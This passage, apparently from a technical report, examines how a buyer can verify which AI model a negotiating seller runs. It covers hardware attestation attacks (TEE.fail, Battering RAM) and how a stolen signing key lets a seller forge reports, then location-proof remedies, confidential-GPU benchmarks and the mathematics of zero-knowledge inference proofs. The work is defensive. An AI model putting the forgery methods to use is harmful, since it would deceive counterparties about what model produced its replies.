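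WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Intel describes WireTap as passive, because it only reads the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM is active and makes two addresses point to the same memory location. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven says its own cost under 50 euros.

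TEE.fail extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues report that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted Intel's certified signing key from a machine that Intel's service listed as "UpToDate", meaning fully patched and trustworthy.

With that key they could sign any TDX report, even for software running without protection. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if the GPU were theirs. This let them run a language-model application built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for confidential programs, outside any trusted environment while it still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did not need to break the GPU or extract its key, because a false CPU report removes any assurance that the software connecting the two chips is running.

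Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that a cryptographic library was using inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. A feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor does not hide it from someone with access to the memory bus. According to Unmitigated Risk's chronology, their attack, TEE.fail, also extracted AMD's attestation keys, but the researchers' own summary does not claim this. The difference matters little to the buyer, because sk is the kind of key they did extract. A seller who had it could attach a genuine report to a reply from any model.

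In either case, all eight of the buyer's checks would pass. With a stolen Intel key, the seller writes a report containing the expected measurement and the hash of a public key the seller generated, obtains GPU evidence from a genuine machine, and signs each reply together with the buyer's latest nonce and the published C. The seller can then claim that the announced agent refused an offer of 60 when the refusal came from another agent or a person.

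Forging a report could be profitable. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 50. A genuine agent with a floor of 80 loses the sale, but a seller with a forged report can accept 50 and gain 30, while still showing other buyers proof that its floor cannot move. If the amounts are in dollars, 34 such sales cover the $1,000 of equipment used to extract a signing key, and that key can sign reports for as long as its certificate remains valid.

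### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD both responded that the attacks are outside their threat models. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors and repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations, for the same reason.

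After Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to multi-key memory encryption, a feature of some Xeon processors, as extra protection. But TDX uses multi-key encryption, and TEE.fail later defeated TDX. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot fix the flaw. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In September 2026 Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

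The vendors' position is consistent, since they never promised to protect a machine from its owner. But without that protection, a valid attestation report from a machine the seller holds is weak evidence that the seller ran the model it claims.

InfoQ (2026) describes a later and different kind of attack on AMD's memory protection, reported in August. The exploit works out how the memory controller rearranges physical addresses and uses this to read and write regions that should be inaccessible, including the buffers for microcode patches and tables belonging to the security processor's firmware. InfoQ identifies a risk to bare-metal clouds, where the tenant controls a whole machine. This matters to the buyer because a seller who rents such a machine has far more control over it than the tenant of an ordinary virtual machine.

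### Which remedies help the buyer

Certificates that expire quickly would limit how long a stolen key stays useful, including a key taken from a machine since sold or scrapped. They would do little against an operator who still has the machine and the interposer, because the operator could extract the next key the same way.

Evidence from two vendors adds less than it seems to if the same attacker can defeat both sources. An Intel report and an NVIDIA report have separate roots of trust, but TEE.fail needed to forge only one of them and could borrow the other. The buyer could instead ask the seller to run the agent on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compare the replies, but the same type of equipment works against both makers' processors, so a seller who owned both machines could attack both.

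A tamper-evident enclosure could reveal an interposer, but only to someone who inspects the machine, which a remote buyer can't do. An independent inspector would have to seal the case and return to check it, or the case would need a sensor that erases the keys when someone opens it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register of where particular processors are. Its checks include tamper-evident radio tags and visits by its members, and it adds a machine to the register only after a majority vote.

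Proof that the machine is in a third party's data centre deals with the problem more directly. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs the data centre reads each CPU's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. The buyer's software performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the CPU's evidence matches the one in the certificate. A key stolen from a machine in the seller's office fails this check, because Intel's own certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

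AMD and Intel offer narrower versions. AMD can certify a signing key for a registered cloud provider, so that the report itself shows which provider runs the machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much like Sakurai's certificates but cover only Intel's SGX and TDX. Sakurai's design covers AMD, Intel and Arm processors, though the Arm version was tested on emulated hardware because no production chips were available.

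Rezabek and colleagues use a second chip instead of a list of identifiers. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software the host started and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies that the TPM's key belongs to one of its machines, and the buyer's software compares the TPM's record with the CPU's report. In the stronger version, for a tenant who rents a whole machine, the virtual machine also puts a hash of the TPM-backed key into its own report. A seller who ran the agent at home and relayed the TPM's answers from a rented cloud server would produce a TPM record and a CPU report that do not match.

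This approach checks more of the host's software than an identifier does, but it takes longer. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a signed record from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one, and notes that attackers have broken TPMs too. The prototype runs on Intel TDX. The comparison requires registers that record software after launch, and AMD's SEV-SNP lacks them.

Location proofs also prevent a substitution that ordinary attestation cannot detect. The seller could run the same approved software on two machines, one in a data centre and one in the office, and direct the buyer's connection to the second. Both machines give the same measurements, so the buyer can tell them apart only by checking the identifier against the host's certificate.

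All of these designs still require the buyer to trust the host. Sakurai presents it as an advantage that any organisation can certify its own machines, but a certificate from the seller's company would be worthless here, so the buyer has to insist on a host with no stake in the sale. The host's staff must keep the seller away from the hardware, and the host must withdraw a machine's certificate when the machine leaves the building. If the seller owned a machine before it entered the data centre, the seller may already have extracted its keys, which would carry the right identifier. Sakurai suggests that the organisation reset the platform's keys when it installs a machine, which Intel's SGX allows.

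## How much does confidential mode slow inference?

Confidential mode on current GPUs reduces throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, by about 1% to 3% when the software is adapted to it. With standard software, the same GPUs can lose more than a third of their throughput. Confidential mode slows traffic into and out of the GPU but barely slows the arithmetic inside it, and the software determines how often the GPU has to wait for that traffic.

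### Where the delay arises

A GPU normally reads data directly from the computer's main memory, but in confidential mode all data passes through shared memory in encrypted form. Yin and Wang found in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) that this slowed transfers to NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, from 55 to 11 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that only about one CPU core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU, so extra threads do not help.

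The lower bandwidth matters little while a model is answering, because the weights stay on the GPU and only a few kilobytes cross for each token. Commands cost more. The CPU has to tell the GPU to start each small program, called a kernel, and one step of text generation can take hundreds of these launches. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, where the command travels over an encrypted channel. They also ran a model with 9 billion weights on one B200, another Blackwell GPU, with about 185 launches per step:

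185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

A normal step took 4.5 milliseconds and a confidential one took 6.8, so throughput fell by a third. If the seller's agent ran on this system, a 200-token reply would take about half a second longer.

Recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it with a single command reduces this slowdown. NVIDIA calls the recorded sequence a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made each step take 141% longer without a graph and 4% longer with one.

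Another delay comes after each step, when the GPU sends the new token back to the CPU. Inference software normally prepares the next step while this copy runs. According to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), the copy can block the program in confidential mode, which leaves the GPU idle until the CPU is ready again. Adapted software runs the copy in a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

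When a model runs on several GPUs, confidential mode also slows the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid found that Blackwell's encrypted links lose 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, and that a small write to another GPU takes 14.5 microseconds rather than 3.7. They attribute this to encryption, but Verma and Drean measured nearly the same fixed delay on Hopper GPUs, which leave this traffic unencrypted, and suspect that the GPU's firmware causes it. On Blackwell, confidential mode also stops the switch between the GPUs from adding up their partial results, so the GPUs have to do this themselves.

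### Why larger jobs lose less

Once data and commands have reached the GPU, the work runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of the normal rate. A test that mainly moved data within the GPU's own memory ran at 91% of the normal rate.

Confidential mode adds a roughly fixed delay to each step, so the relative slowdown is smaller when a larger model or batch makes the step take longer. On one H200, a Hopper GPU, Verma and Drean found a throughput loss of 8% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 1% for one with 70 billion. The delay from traffic between GPUs is an exception, because that traffic grows with the batch.

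A faster GPU has the opposite effect because it shortens t. Yin and Wang report that the inference program vLLM slows by about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, although the two machines ran different versions of vLLM.

### Measurements from 2026

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran each test on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, first with both CPU and GPU protections on and then with both off. Their main model was MiniMax-M2.7, which uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion weights per token. With 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.8% in one series of repeated runs and 3.6% in another. On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%, because the GPUs exchanged less data. Four GPUs still achieved 94% of the throughput of eight.

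Confidential mode slows short replies more than long ones. In single runs, the slowdown was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. Reading the prompt requires GPUs to exchange large amounts of data, and the delay this adds is a larger share of the total time when the reply is short. A bargaining agent that answers in a few sentences would have a slowdown closer to 14.4% if it ran on several GPUs.

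The slowdown also depends heavily on the software. In the same study, Qwen3-8B on a single B200 lost 34% to 39% with the standard release of SGLang, another inference program, because the GPU kept waiting for the copy after each step. A version of SGLang with NVIDIA's fixes showed no measurable loss when running a 72-billion-weight model with up to 32 requests.

Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, found much larger slowdowns with vLLM, which had not been adapted. When they ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, the time between tokens rose by 118% with one request and by 49% with 32 long requests. Asad and Grunseid measured no slowdown with one request on eight B200s running adapted software. The models and GPUs differed, but software probably accounts for most of the gap.

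Yin and Wang, of Phala, report losses of 13% to 27% with vLLM on the B300. vLLM tries to overlap copying with other work, but in confidential mode this made each step slower, and turning it off recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Their B300 figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of exact percentages.

NVIDIA claims that confidential mode delivers "up to 98%" of normal performance, based on Qwen3.5-397B running on B300s with adapted software. In NVIDIA's own results, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and the loss was 2% or less in only two of the fourteen settings.

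A customer who rents a single GPU may see a different slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a Google Cloud machine with one H100. At ten requests per second, confidential mode cut Mistral-7B's throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0%. At five requests per second, it cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. Wang and colleagues report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential rate.

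The time to first token, the delay before a reply begins, rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. Requests spent most of that delay waiting in a queue, because the GPU completed only about 1.5 Mistral requests per second while ten arrived each second. The increase therefore mainly reflects the lower throughput. The completion rate is an estimate based on replies of about 1,000 tokens, the length that the token rates and reply times imply.

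The larger model lost more here, which seems to contradict the rule about size. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, but a likely one is that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, fewer than Mistral's 7 billion. The ratio d/t depends on the work done per step rather than the model's total size.

*EnclaveX* (2026), a study of a system that attests individual programs inside a confidential virtual machine, reported larger slowdowns for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. The time between tokens rose by 35% to 74%, and the time to first token by 11% to 38%. Both increases shrank as the work per request or per batch grew.

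### Earlier studies

In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues compared confidential GPUs with running the whole model on confidential CPUs. Llama2-7B lost 4.4% to 7.5% of its throughput on an H100, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. On a CPU under Intel TDX, Llama2 models lost 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running without a virtual machine, partly because any virtual machine adds some overhead. The GPU was much faster, but for small batches each token cost up to twice as much as on the CPU. The prices evened out at a batch size of 128, so a small agent with few conversations may be cheaper to run on a CPU.

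*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied a service that keeps swapping models. One H100 served three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each but could hold only one at a time. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. The loss came from sending weights through the encrypted channel at every swap. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. The service met a 40-second deadline for about 50% of requests in confidential mode and 70% without it.

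The first widely cited figures came from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024). On an H100, confidential mode reduced Llama-3.1-8B's throughput by 6.85% and increased the time to its first token by 19%, but it had no measurable effect on the 70-billion-weight version. However, the larger model was a compressed copy that produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. A delay of a few milliseconds would hardly show at that speed, so this result is weak evidence of how confidential mode affects a fast server running a large model.

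### Why the figures differ

The table gives every throughput loss as a share of the unprotected rate. A dash means that the study gives no comparable figure.

| Study | Conditions | Throughput loss | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang, 32 requests | 2.8–3.6% | – |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, SGLang without overlapped copying, 16–64 requests | 1.7–2.8% | +2% to +8% |
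| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang, 16–64 requests | 34–39% | +58% at 64 requests |
| Verma and Drean | 1 B300, Gemma 4 31B, standard vLLM, 8 requests | 11–22% | – |
| Yin and Wang | B300, several models, vLLM | 13–27% | – |
| NVIDIA (vendor) | B300s, Qwen3.5-397B, adapted SGLang, 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100, Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | +21.8% |
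| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | +27.8% |
| *EnclaveX* | H200, Llama-3.1-8B, various batch sizes | about 26–43%, from the time between tokens | +11% to +38% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100, Llama2-7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% | – |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100, three models swapped in and out | 31–41% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100, Llama-3.1-8B, one request at a time | 6.9% | +19% |

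The largest differences come from software, since the penalties above 30% occur in programs that wait for each copy or services that reload models. Much of the remaining variation comes from the amount of work per step. Newer hardware does not guarantee a smaller penalty, because a faster GPU spends less time computing, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the total. Most of the 2026 figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, though Phala and Tinfoil report larger penalties than NVIDIA does.

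### What 1,000 GPU-hours become

Suppose a service needs 1,000 GPU-hours without protection. If confidential mode loses a share L of throughput, the same work takes 1,000 / (1 − L) hours. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B, this gives:

1,000 × 1,459 / 1,239 ≈ 1,177 GPU-hours

Although the loss is 15.0%, the service needs 177 extra hours because the GPUs also run at the slower rate during those hours. Qwen3-30B-A3B would need about 211 extra hours. A loss of 3%, as on the tuned eight-GPU system, adds 31 hours, while the worst result for standard SGLang, 38.9%, adds 637. For a service of this size, adapting the software could save far more hours than the protection itself requires.

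### Start-up costs

*EnclaveX* reports that attesting an Intel TDX virtual machine and its H200 GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. A remote check would take somewhat longer, because the test ran the verifier on the same computer, with Intel's certificates already stored there, and skipped part of the signature checking. A buyer who requested a fresh hardware report before negotiating would still wait only a second or two.

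Hashing the weights takes longer. Tinfoil's one-off preparation of Kimi K2 ran at about 0.7 GB per second.

Besides the hash checks, the encrypted channel can slow loading at every start. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B in confidential mode with the standard loader. A loader that opened several encrypted channels in parallel and reused them took 8.4 seconds. For a server that restarts once a day, even the slower load takes only 0.3% of the day. But with the standard loader, a seller who loaded the agent afresh for each negotiation would keep every buyer waiting almost five minutes.

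## How can inference be proved without trusting hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the buyer check the model's arithmetic without trusting the seller's hardware. The seller can run the agent on any machine and tamper with it freely, but has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for a reply that the committed weights do not yield. The buyer may have neither the weights nor the computing power to repeat the calculation, so the seller must instead answer questions about random combinations of the numbers in it. A seller who has changed any of those numbers will almost certainly give inconsistent answers.

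### The statement and its three properties

Everyone can see the architecture F, the input x, the reply y and the commitment C. The seed for choosing tokens is also public, and here it counts as part of x. The seller claims to know weights W and a salt s for which

C = Commit(W, s) and y = F(W, x)

The proof must show that the seller knows a set of weights that matches the commitment C and produces the reply. A short hash has far fewer possible values than there are possible models, so countless sets of weights match the same C. For almost any reply, some of those sets would produce it, so proving only that such weights exist would be useless. But finding a second set that matches C is infeasible, so a seller who proves knowledge of a matching set must have the one used to make the original commitment.

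A proof system for this claim needs three properties. The first is completeness, meaning an honest seller can produce a proof that the buyer's software accepts. Real systems fall slightly short of this. With Solberg's integer version of a model, an honest prover has to abort when certain intermediate values leave their permitted range, because the model is undefined there. Song aims for at most one failure in about a million replies.

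The second property is soundness. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) defines it for inference as the guarantee that a provider with realistic computing power has at most a negligible probability of getting a reply other than F(W, x) accepted. Song requires a stronger form, knowledge soundness, which means that a procedure can recover the secret data from any program able to produce valid proofs, so the program must have had the data.

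The third is zero knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about W except that the claim is true. Cryptographers define this through a simulator, a program that produces fake proofs without access to W but can choose the verifier's random questions in advance. If nobody can tell the fake proofs from real ones, the buyer cannot learn anything about W from a real one. The definition depends on what information the simulator is given. Song gives it the request, the visible reply, the usage counts that the service already returns, the commitment and some public limits on size, so even the number of layers stays secret. FlashProve conceals the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

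*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies three building blocks that recur in proofs of neural networks: commitments, lookup tables and a protocol called sumcheck. Sumcheck is easiest to understand after a simpler check of a matrix product.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the computation in inference is matrix multiplication. Suppose the buyer has two small matrices, A and B, and the seller claims that their product is C'. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97.

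A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], C' = [[4, 4], [10, 8]]

The buyer could multiply A by B, but a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s is cheaper for large matrices. The buyer picks a random vector, here r = (5, 7), and compares A(Br) with C'r:

- Br = (10, 19)
- A(Br) = (48, 106) = (48, 9)
- C'r = (48, 106) = (48, 9)

The two sides agree. If the seller changes the last entry of C' from 8 to 9, C'r becomes (48, 113), which is (48, 16) modulo 97, and the check fails.

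A false product can pass by luck. If a false row differs from the true one by (d1, d2), it passes only when d1·r1 + d2·r2 = 0 modulo 97. When d2 is not zero, exactly one of the 97 possible values of r2 satisfies this for any given r1, and the same argument applies to r1 when d1 is not zero. A false product therefore has at most a one in 97 chance of passing. Using two independent vectors lowers this to at most one in 9,409, and a larger modulus lowers it much further.

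For two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices, the ordinary method of multiplication takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the check takes 79 million.

The buyer must choose r after the seller has fixed C'. A seller who knew r would be (5, 7) could add 7 to one entry and subtract 5 from the next, turning the second row from (10, 8) into (17, 3). The check would still give 5·17 + 7·3 = 106.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025; not the Wang who wrote NanoZK) uses a related check for ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the DeepSeek-V3 model. The check multiplies the entries of the product by successive powers of a random number z and adds the results. If z is 3, the four entries of C' give 4 + 4·3 + 10·9 + 8·27 = 322, which is 31 modulo 97, and a matching calculation from A and B also gives 31. A false 2 by 2 product can pass for up to three values of z, and a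 false 5,120 by 5,120 product for up to 26 million, so this check needs a very large modulus.

### Reducing a layer to one random point

In a real proof, the buyer doesn't have matrix A, which contains intermediate values from the model, or matrix B, which contains the secret weights. Sumcheck, a protocol from 1992, reduces a claim about their whole product to a claim about one value from each matrix.

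It first turns each matrix into a polynomial. Two numbers a0 and a1 become (1 − t)·a0 + t·a1, which equals a0 at t = 0 and a1 at t = 1 and mixes the two everywhere else. A longer list needs one variable for each binary digit of the position, so a list of 5,120 entries, padded with zeros to 8,192, needs 13 variables. Cryptographers call this construction the multilinear extension. Qu, Sun and colleagues use it in *zkGPT*, a proof system for GPT-2, and Solberg uses it too.

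Suppose the buyer picks 5 as the row coordinate and 7 as the column coordinate. The seller mixes the rows of C' in the proportions 1 − 5 = −4 and 5, which gives (34, 24), and then mixes those two numbers in the proportions −6 and 7. The result is −36, or 61 modulo 97. Mixing the rows of A in the same way gives (11, 12), and mixing the columns of B gives (−12, 8). If C' is the true product, then

11·(−12) + 12·8 = −36

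The claim about the matrix is now a claim about one sum. In a real layer this sum might have 5,120 terms that the buyer cannot see, so the seller replaces the position in each list with a variable t and sends the product as a polynomial:

g(t) = (11 + t)(−12 + 20t) = 62 + 14t + 20t² (modulo 97)

The buyer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 62 + 96 = 158, which is 61 modulo 97, as claimed. The buyer then picks a random t, say 3, and computes g(3) = 90. The seller states that A is 14 at (5, 3) and B is 48 at (3, 7). These values are consistent with g, since 14·48 is 90 modulo 97. With 8,192 terms there would be 13 such rounds, each halving the number of terms, and the last would still leave one value from each matrix.

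If the seller uses the false matrix with 9 as its last entry, its value at (5, 7) is 96 instead of 61, so the true g fails the first check and the seller has to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t, so the chance is at least 95 in 97 that the buyer's t leaves the seller with a false claim about A or B. In general, the chance that a false claim survives is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by the number of possible random values. Solberg draws these values from a set of about 2^124, so the bound for 13 rounds of quadratics is about 2^−119.

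The verifier can use the commitment to confirm that B has the value 48 at (3, 7). A holds the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the claim that A has the value 14 at (5, 3) becomes the starting point for the previous layer's sumcheck. Cryptographers call this way of chaining sumchecks GKR, after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. In the original version, each step could read only the results of the step before it, so the weights would have had to pass through every earlier layer unchanged. Qu and colleagues use a later variant in which any layer can read the committed weights directly.

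### Why the model has to become integers

These checks rely on exact equality, and floating-point rounding would sometimes make an honest seller fail them.

The modulus must be prime because the argument about luck assumes that an equation such as d·r = 0 has only one solution when d is not zero. If the modulus were 100, the equation 50·r = 0 would have fifty solutions, so the buyer would miss an error of 50 half the time. The integers modulo a prime form a finite field, in which every number except zero has an inverse and a polynomial of degree n has at most n roots.

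Converting a model to integers means dividing its weights by a scale and rounding. For the toy weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07, a scale of 0.50/127 gives 30, −127, 84 and 18. In a field with modulus p, −127 becomes p − 127. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so the model has to rescale and round its results repeatedly. Solberg restricts the scales to powers of two, so rescaling only removes or adds binary digits.

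A proof can express the rules of floating-point arithmetic as equations over a field, but Qu and colleagues report that an earlier system needed thousands of relations to prove division and exponentiation. Systems that prove every step therefore usually use an integer version of the model, which may give different replies from the original.

### Values that wrap around

A calculation can be correct modulo p but wrong for ordinary integers, and a cheating seller could exploit the difference. Suppose the model has to divide 60 by 8 and round to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The answer is 8. To prove that c is the rounded result, the seller shows that

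0 ≤ 60 + 4 − 8c < 8

With c = 8, the middle expression is 0, which is in range. But with c = 20, it is −96, which equals 1 modulo 97 and is also in range. A seller could therefore claim that 7.5 rounds to 20 and still pass the check. An error like this inside the agent could turn a refusal into an acceptance.

The solution is to also require that c lie between 0 and 12. Then 8c is at most 96, so the expression cannot wrap around and only c = 8 passes. Solberg applies such limits to every step of the model, with the prime p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.13 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers stays below 2^29, well under the modulus, but other steps come closer to it. For example, 130,050 · 2^14 equals p + 32,767, so without an extra limit a prover could treat a sum of squares of 130,050 as about 2. This would badly distort the step that normalises a layer's values.

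Such errors are easy to make. Before Solberg added one of these limits during development, a randomised search found false values that the checks would have accepted.

A larger field makes wrapping much easier to avoid. Systems based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, which can hold any intermediate value of a language model. However, Xia and colleagues point out that ordinary hardware needs several smaller multiplications to do one of that size. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field. Solberg's 31-bit numbers are faster, but there are too few of them to draw random questions from safely, so the questions come from a larger field built on the small one.

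### Lookup tables

Softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, which additions and multiplications do not directly produce. Proof systems therefore put every permitted input-output pair in a public table and prove that each pair the model used appears there. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 entries per function.

Solberg and several other systems prove this with a method called LogUp. A random number β first merges each pair into a single number, x + β·f(x). Suppose the merged table contains 2, 5 and 9, and the model used 5 twice and 2 once. For a random Z, adding up 1/(Z − a) over every number a that the model used gives

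2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2)

The seller states how often each table entry occurred, and the sum calculated from those counts must match the first sum. If the model had used 6, the first sum would include 1/(Z − 6), and no counts for 2, 5 and 9 could reproduce it, except at a few unlucky values of Z.

Wrapping can defeat this check too. Modulo 97, using the false value 6 exactly 97 times adds 97/(Z − 6), which is zero. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, needs about 700 billion lookups, which is more than 300 times Solberg's modulus. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and counts each group separately.

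Qu and colleagues handle division and square roots without tables of answers by having the prover supply the answer and show that it lies in the right range. For example, two comparisons replace a step-by-step calculation of the square root of 50. The root rounded down is 7 because 50 is at least 7² = 49 and less than 8² = 64.

### Opening the weights at a random point

The sumcheck example ended with the claim that B has the value 48 at the point (3, 7). A Merkle tree over the individual weights could not confirm this efficiently, because the value depends on all of them.

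Solberg's commitment encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code. It treats N weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at 2N points and builds the Merkle tree over the results. Two different polynomials with N coefficients agree at fewer than N points, so changing even one weight changes more than half of the encoded values.

To open the commitment, the seller repeatedly folds the list of weights in half. The weights of B, read row by row, are 2, 0, 1 and 2. For the coordinate 7, multiplying the first number in each pair by −6 and the second by 7, then adding, gives −12 and 8. Doing the same with −2 and 3, for the coordinate 3, gives 48. In the real protocol, further random numbers and a sumcheck link the folds to the requested point. The seller also commits to encoded versions of the shorter lists, and the buyer checks at 153 random positions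 that each list follows from the one before. A false fold would cause disagreements at so many positions that these checks would very probably find one.

### Replacing the buyer's questions with hashes

So far, the buyer sends random numbers and waits for answers. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this exchange by having the seller compute each random number as a hash of the public statement and everything the seller has sent so far. Changing an entry of C' changes the hash and therefore the vector r, so the trick of adding 7 and subtracting 5 no longer works.

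The seller can then send the proof as a single file, which the buyer can show to an arbitrator months later. But Qu and colleagues note that proof systems based on a technique called VOLE cannot be converted this way and need gigabytes of communication between prover and verifier.

Without a live questioner, however, the seller can make as many attempts as they like in private and send only one that passes. If each attempt had a 1 in 97 chance, the seller would need about 97 attempts. Serious systems therefore need a far smaller chance that a false proof passes. Solberg calculates a chance of 2^−103 per attempt and multiplies it by the number of hashes the seller can compute. Even 2^64 attempts leave a chance of about 2^−39, or one in 550 billion. Part of this protection comes from making the prover solve a hash puzzle, which takes about a billion tries, before learning which positions of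 the commitment to open.

### Masking the answers

Without masking, these answers leak the weights. When the buyer learns that B has the value 48 at (3, 7), this gives an equation in the four secret entries:

12·b00 − 14·b01 − 18·b10 + 21·b11 = 48

Four such equations are usually enough to solve for B. Because Solberg's system has no masking, its proofs gradually reveal the weights.

A seller can hide a sumcheck answer by adding a random polynomial to it. Suppose the seller commits to m(t) = 31 + 5t + 40t² and announces that m(0) + m(1) = 10 modulo 97. The buyer then picks a random multiplier, say 2, and the seller sends g + 2m:

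27 + 24t + 3t²

The buyer checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 61 + 2·10 = 81, which they do. Because m was random, the buyer learns nothing about the original 62, 14 and 20 from the coefficients 27, 24 and 3, beyond the sum it already knew. The values at the end, 14 and 48, also need masks.

The commitment also needs protection, because each opening reveals some encoded weights. If the seller adds k random coefficients to the polynomial before encoding it, any k encoded values reveal nothing about the weights. Fixed padding can therefore support only a limited number of proofs. FlashProve's hiding commitment also has a limit, which Solberg puts at 688,127 batches of requests. Song avoids the limit by opening the weights inside another proof, so the verifier never sees the encoded values.

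Even when the numbers are masked, the way the seller produces the proof may reveal information about the model. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes could leak information about the weights. Song adds that failures can leak information too, because whether a prover succeeds may depend on hidden values inside the model. A buyer who sent many carefully chosen messages could learn something about those values from which messages came back without a proof.

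### One transformer layer, from output back to input

Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer takes a row of numbers for every token and returns an updated row. In Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's main example, each row has 5,120 numbers and there are 64 layers. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP, which transforms each row separately. Each step adds its result to the row it started with.

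The seller first runs the model forward and commits to the trace, because the random questions must come after the seller has fixed every value. The reply is already known, so a single forward pass covers all its tokens. The proof then works backwards from the reply. If the agent always picks the highest-scoring token, the seller proves that none of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary scored higher than the one in the reply. This leads to a claim about the last layer's output at one random point. In slightly simplified form, the proof of that layer proceeds as follows:

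1. The layer's output is the sum of the MLP's result and the row that entered the MLP. A claim about the sum becomes one claim about each part.
2. The MLP's result is a rounded matrix product. Range checks prove the rounding, and a sumcheck reduces the product to one value of the weight matrix and one value of its input.
3. That input comes from two other matrix products. One of them passes through a curve called SiLU, which a lookup table covers, and the model then multiplies the two results together. Two more sumchecks lead back through their weight matrices.
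4. Both matrices read the same normalised row. A sumcheck proves the sum of squares used for normalising, and a table supplies the inverse square root. This leaves a claim about the row between the two halves of the layer.
5. That row is the sum of the layer's input and attention's result. Another sumcheck leads back through attention's output matrix.
6. Behind that matrix is a weighted average of numbers from the current and earlier tokens. A sumcheck over those tokens separates the weighting, which comes from softmax, from the numbers being averaged.
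7. For softmax, the seller subtracts each score from the highest score and looks up the exponential. The table has no entries for negative differences, so the seller cannot name a maximum that is too low. A separate check shows that the maximum is one of the actual scores.
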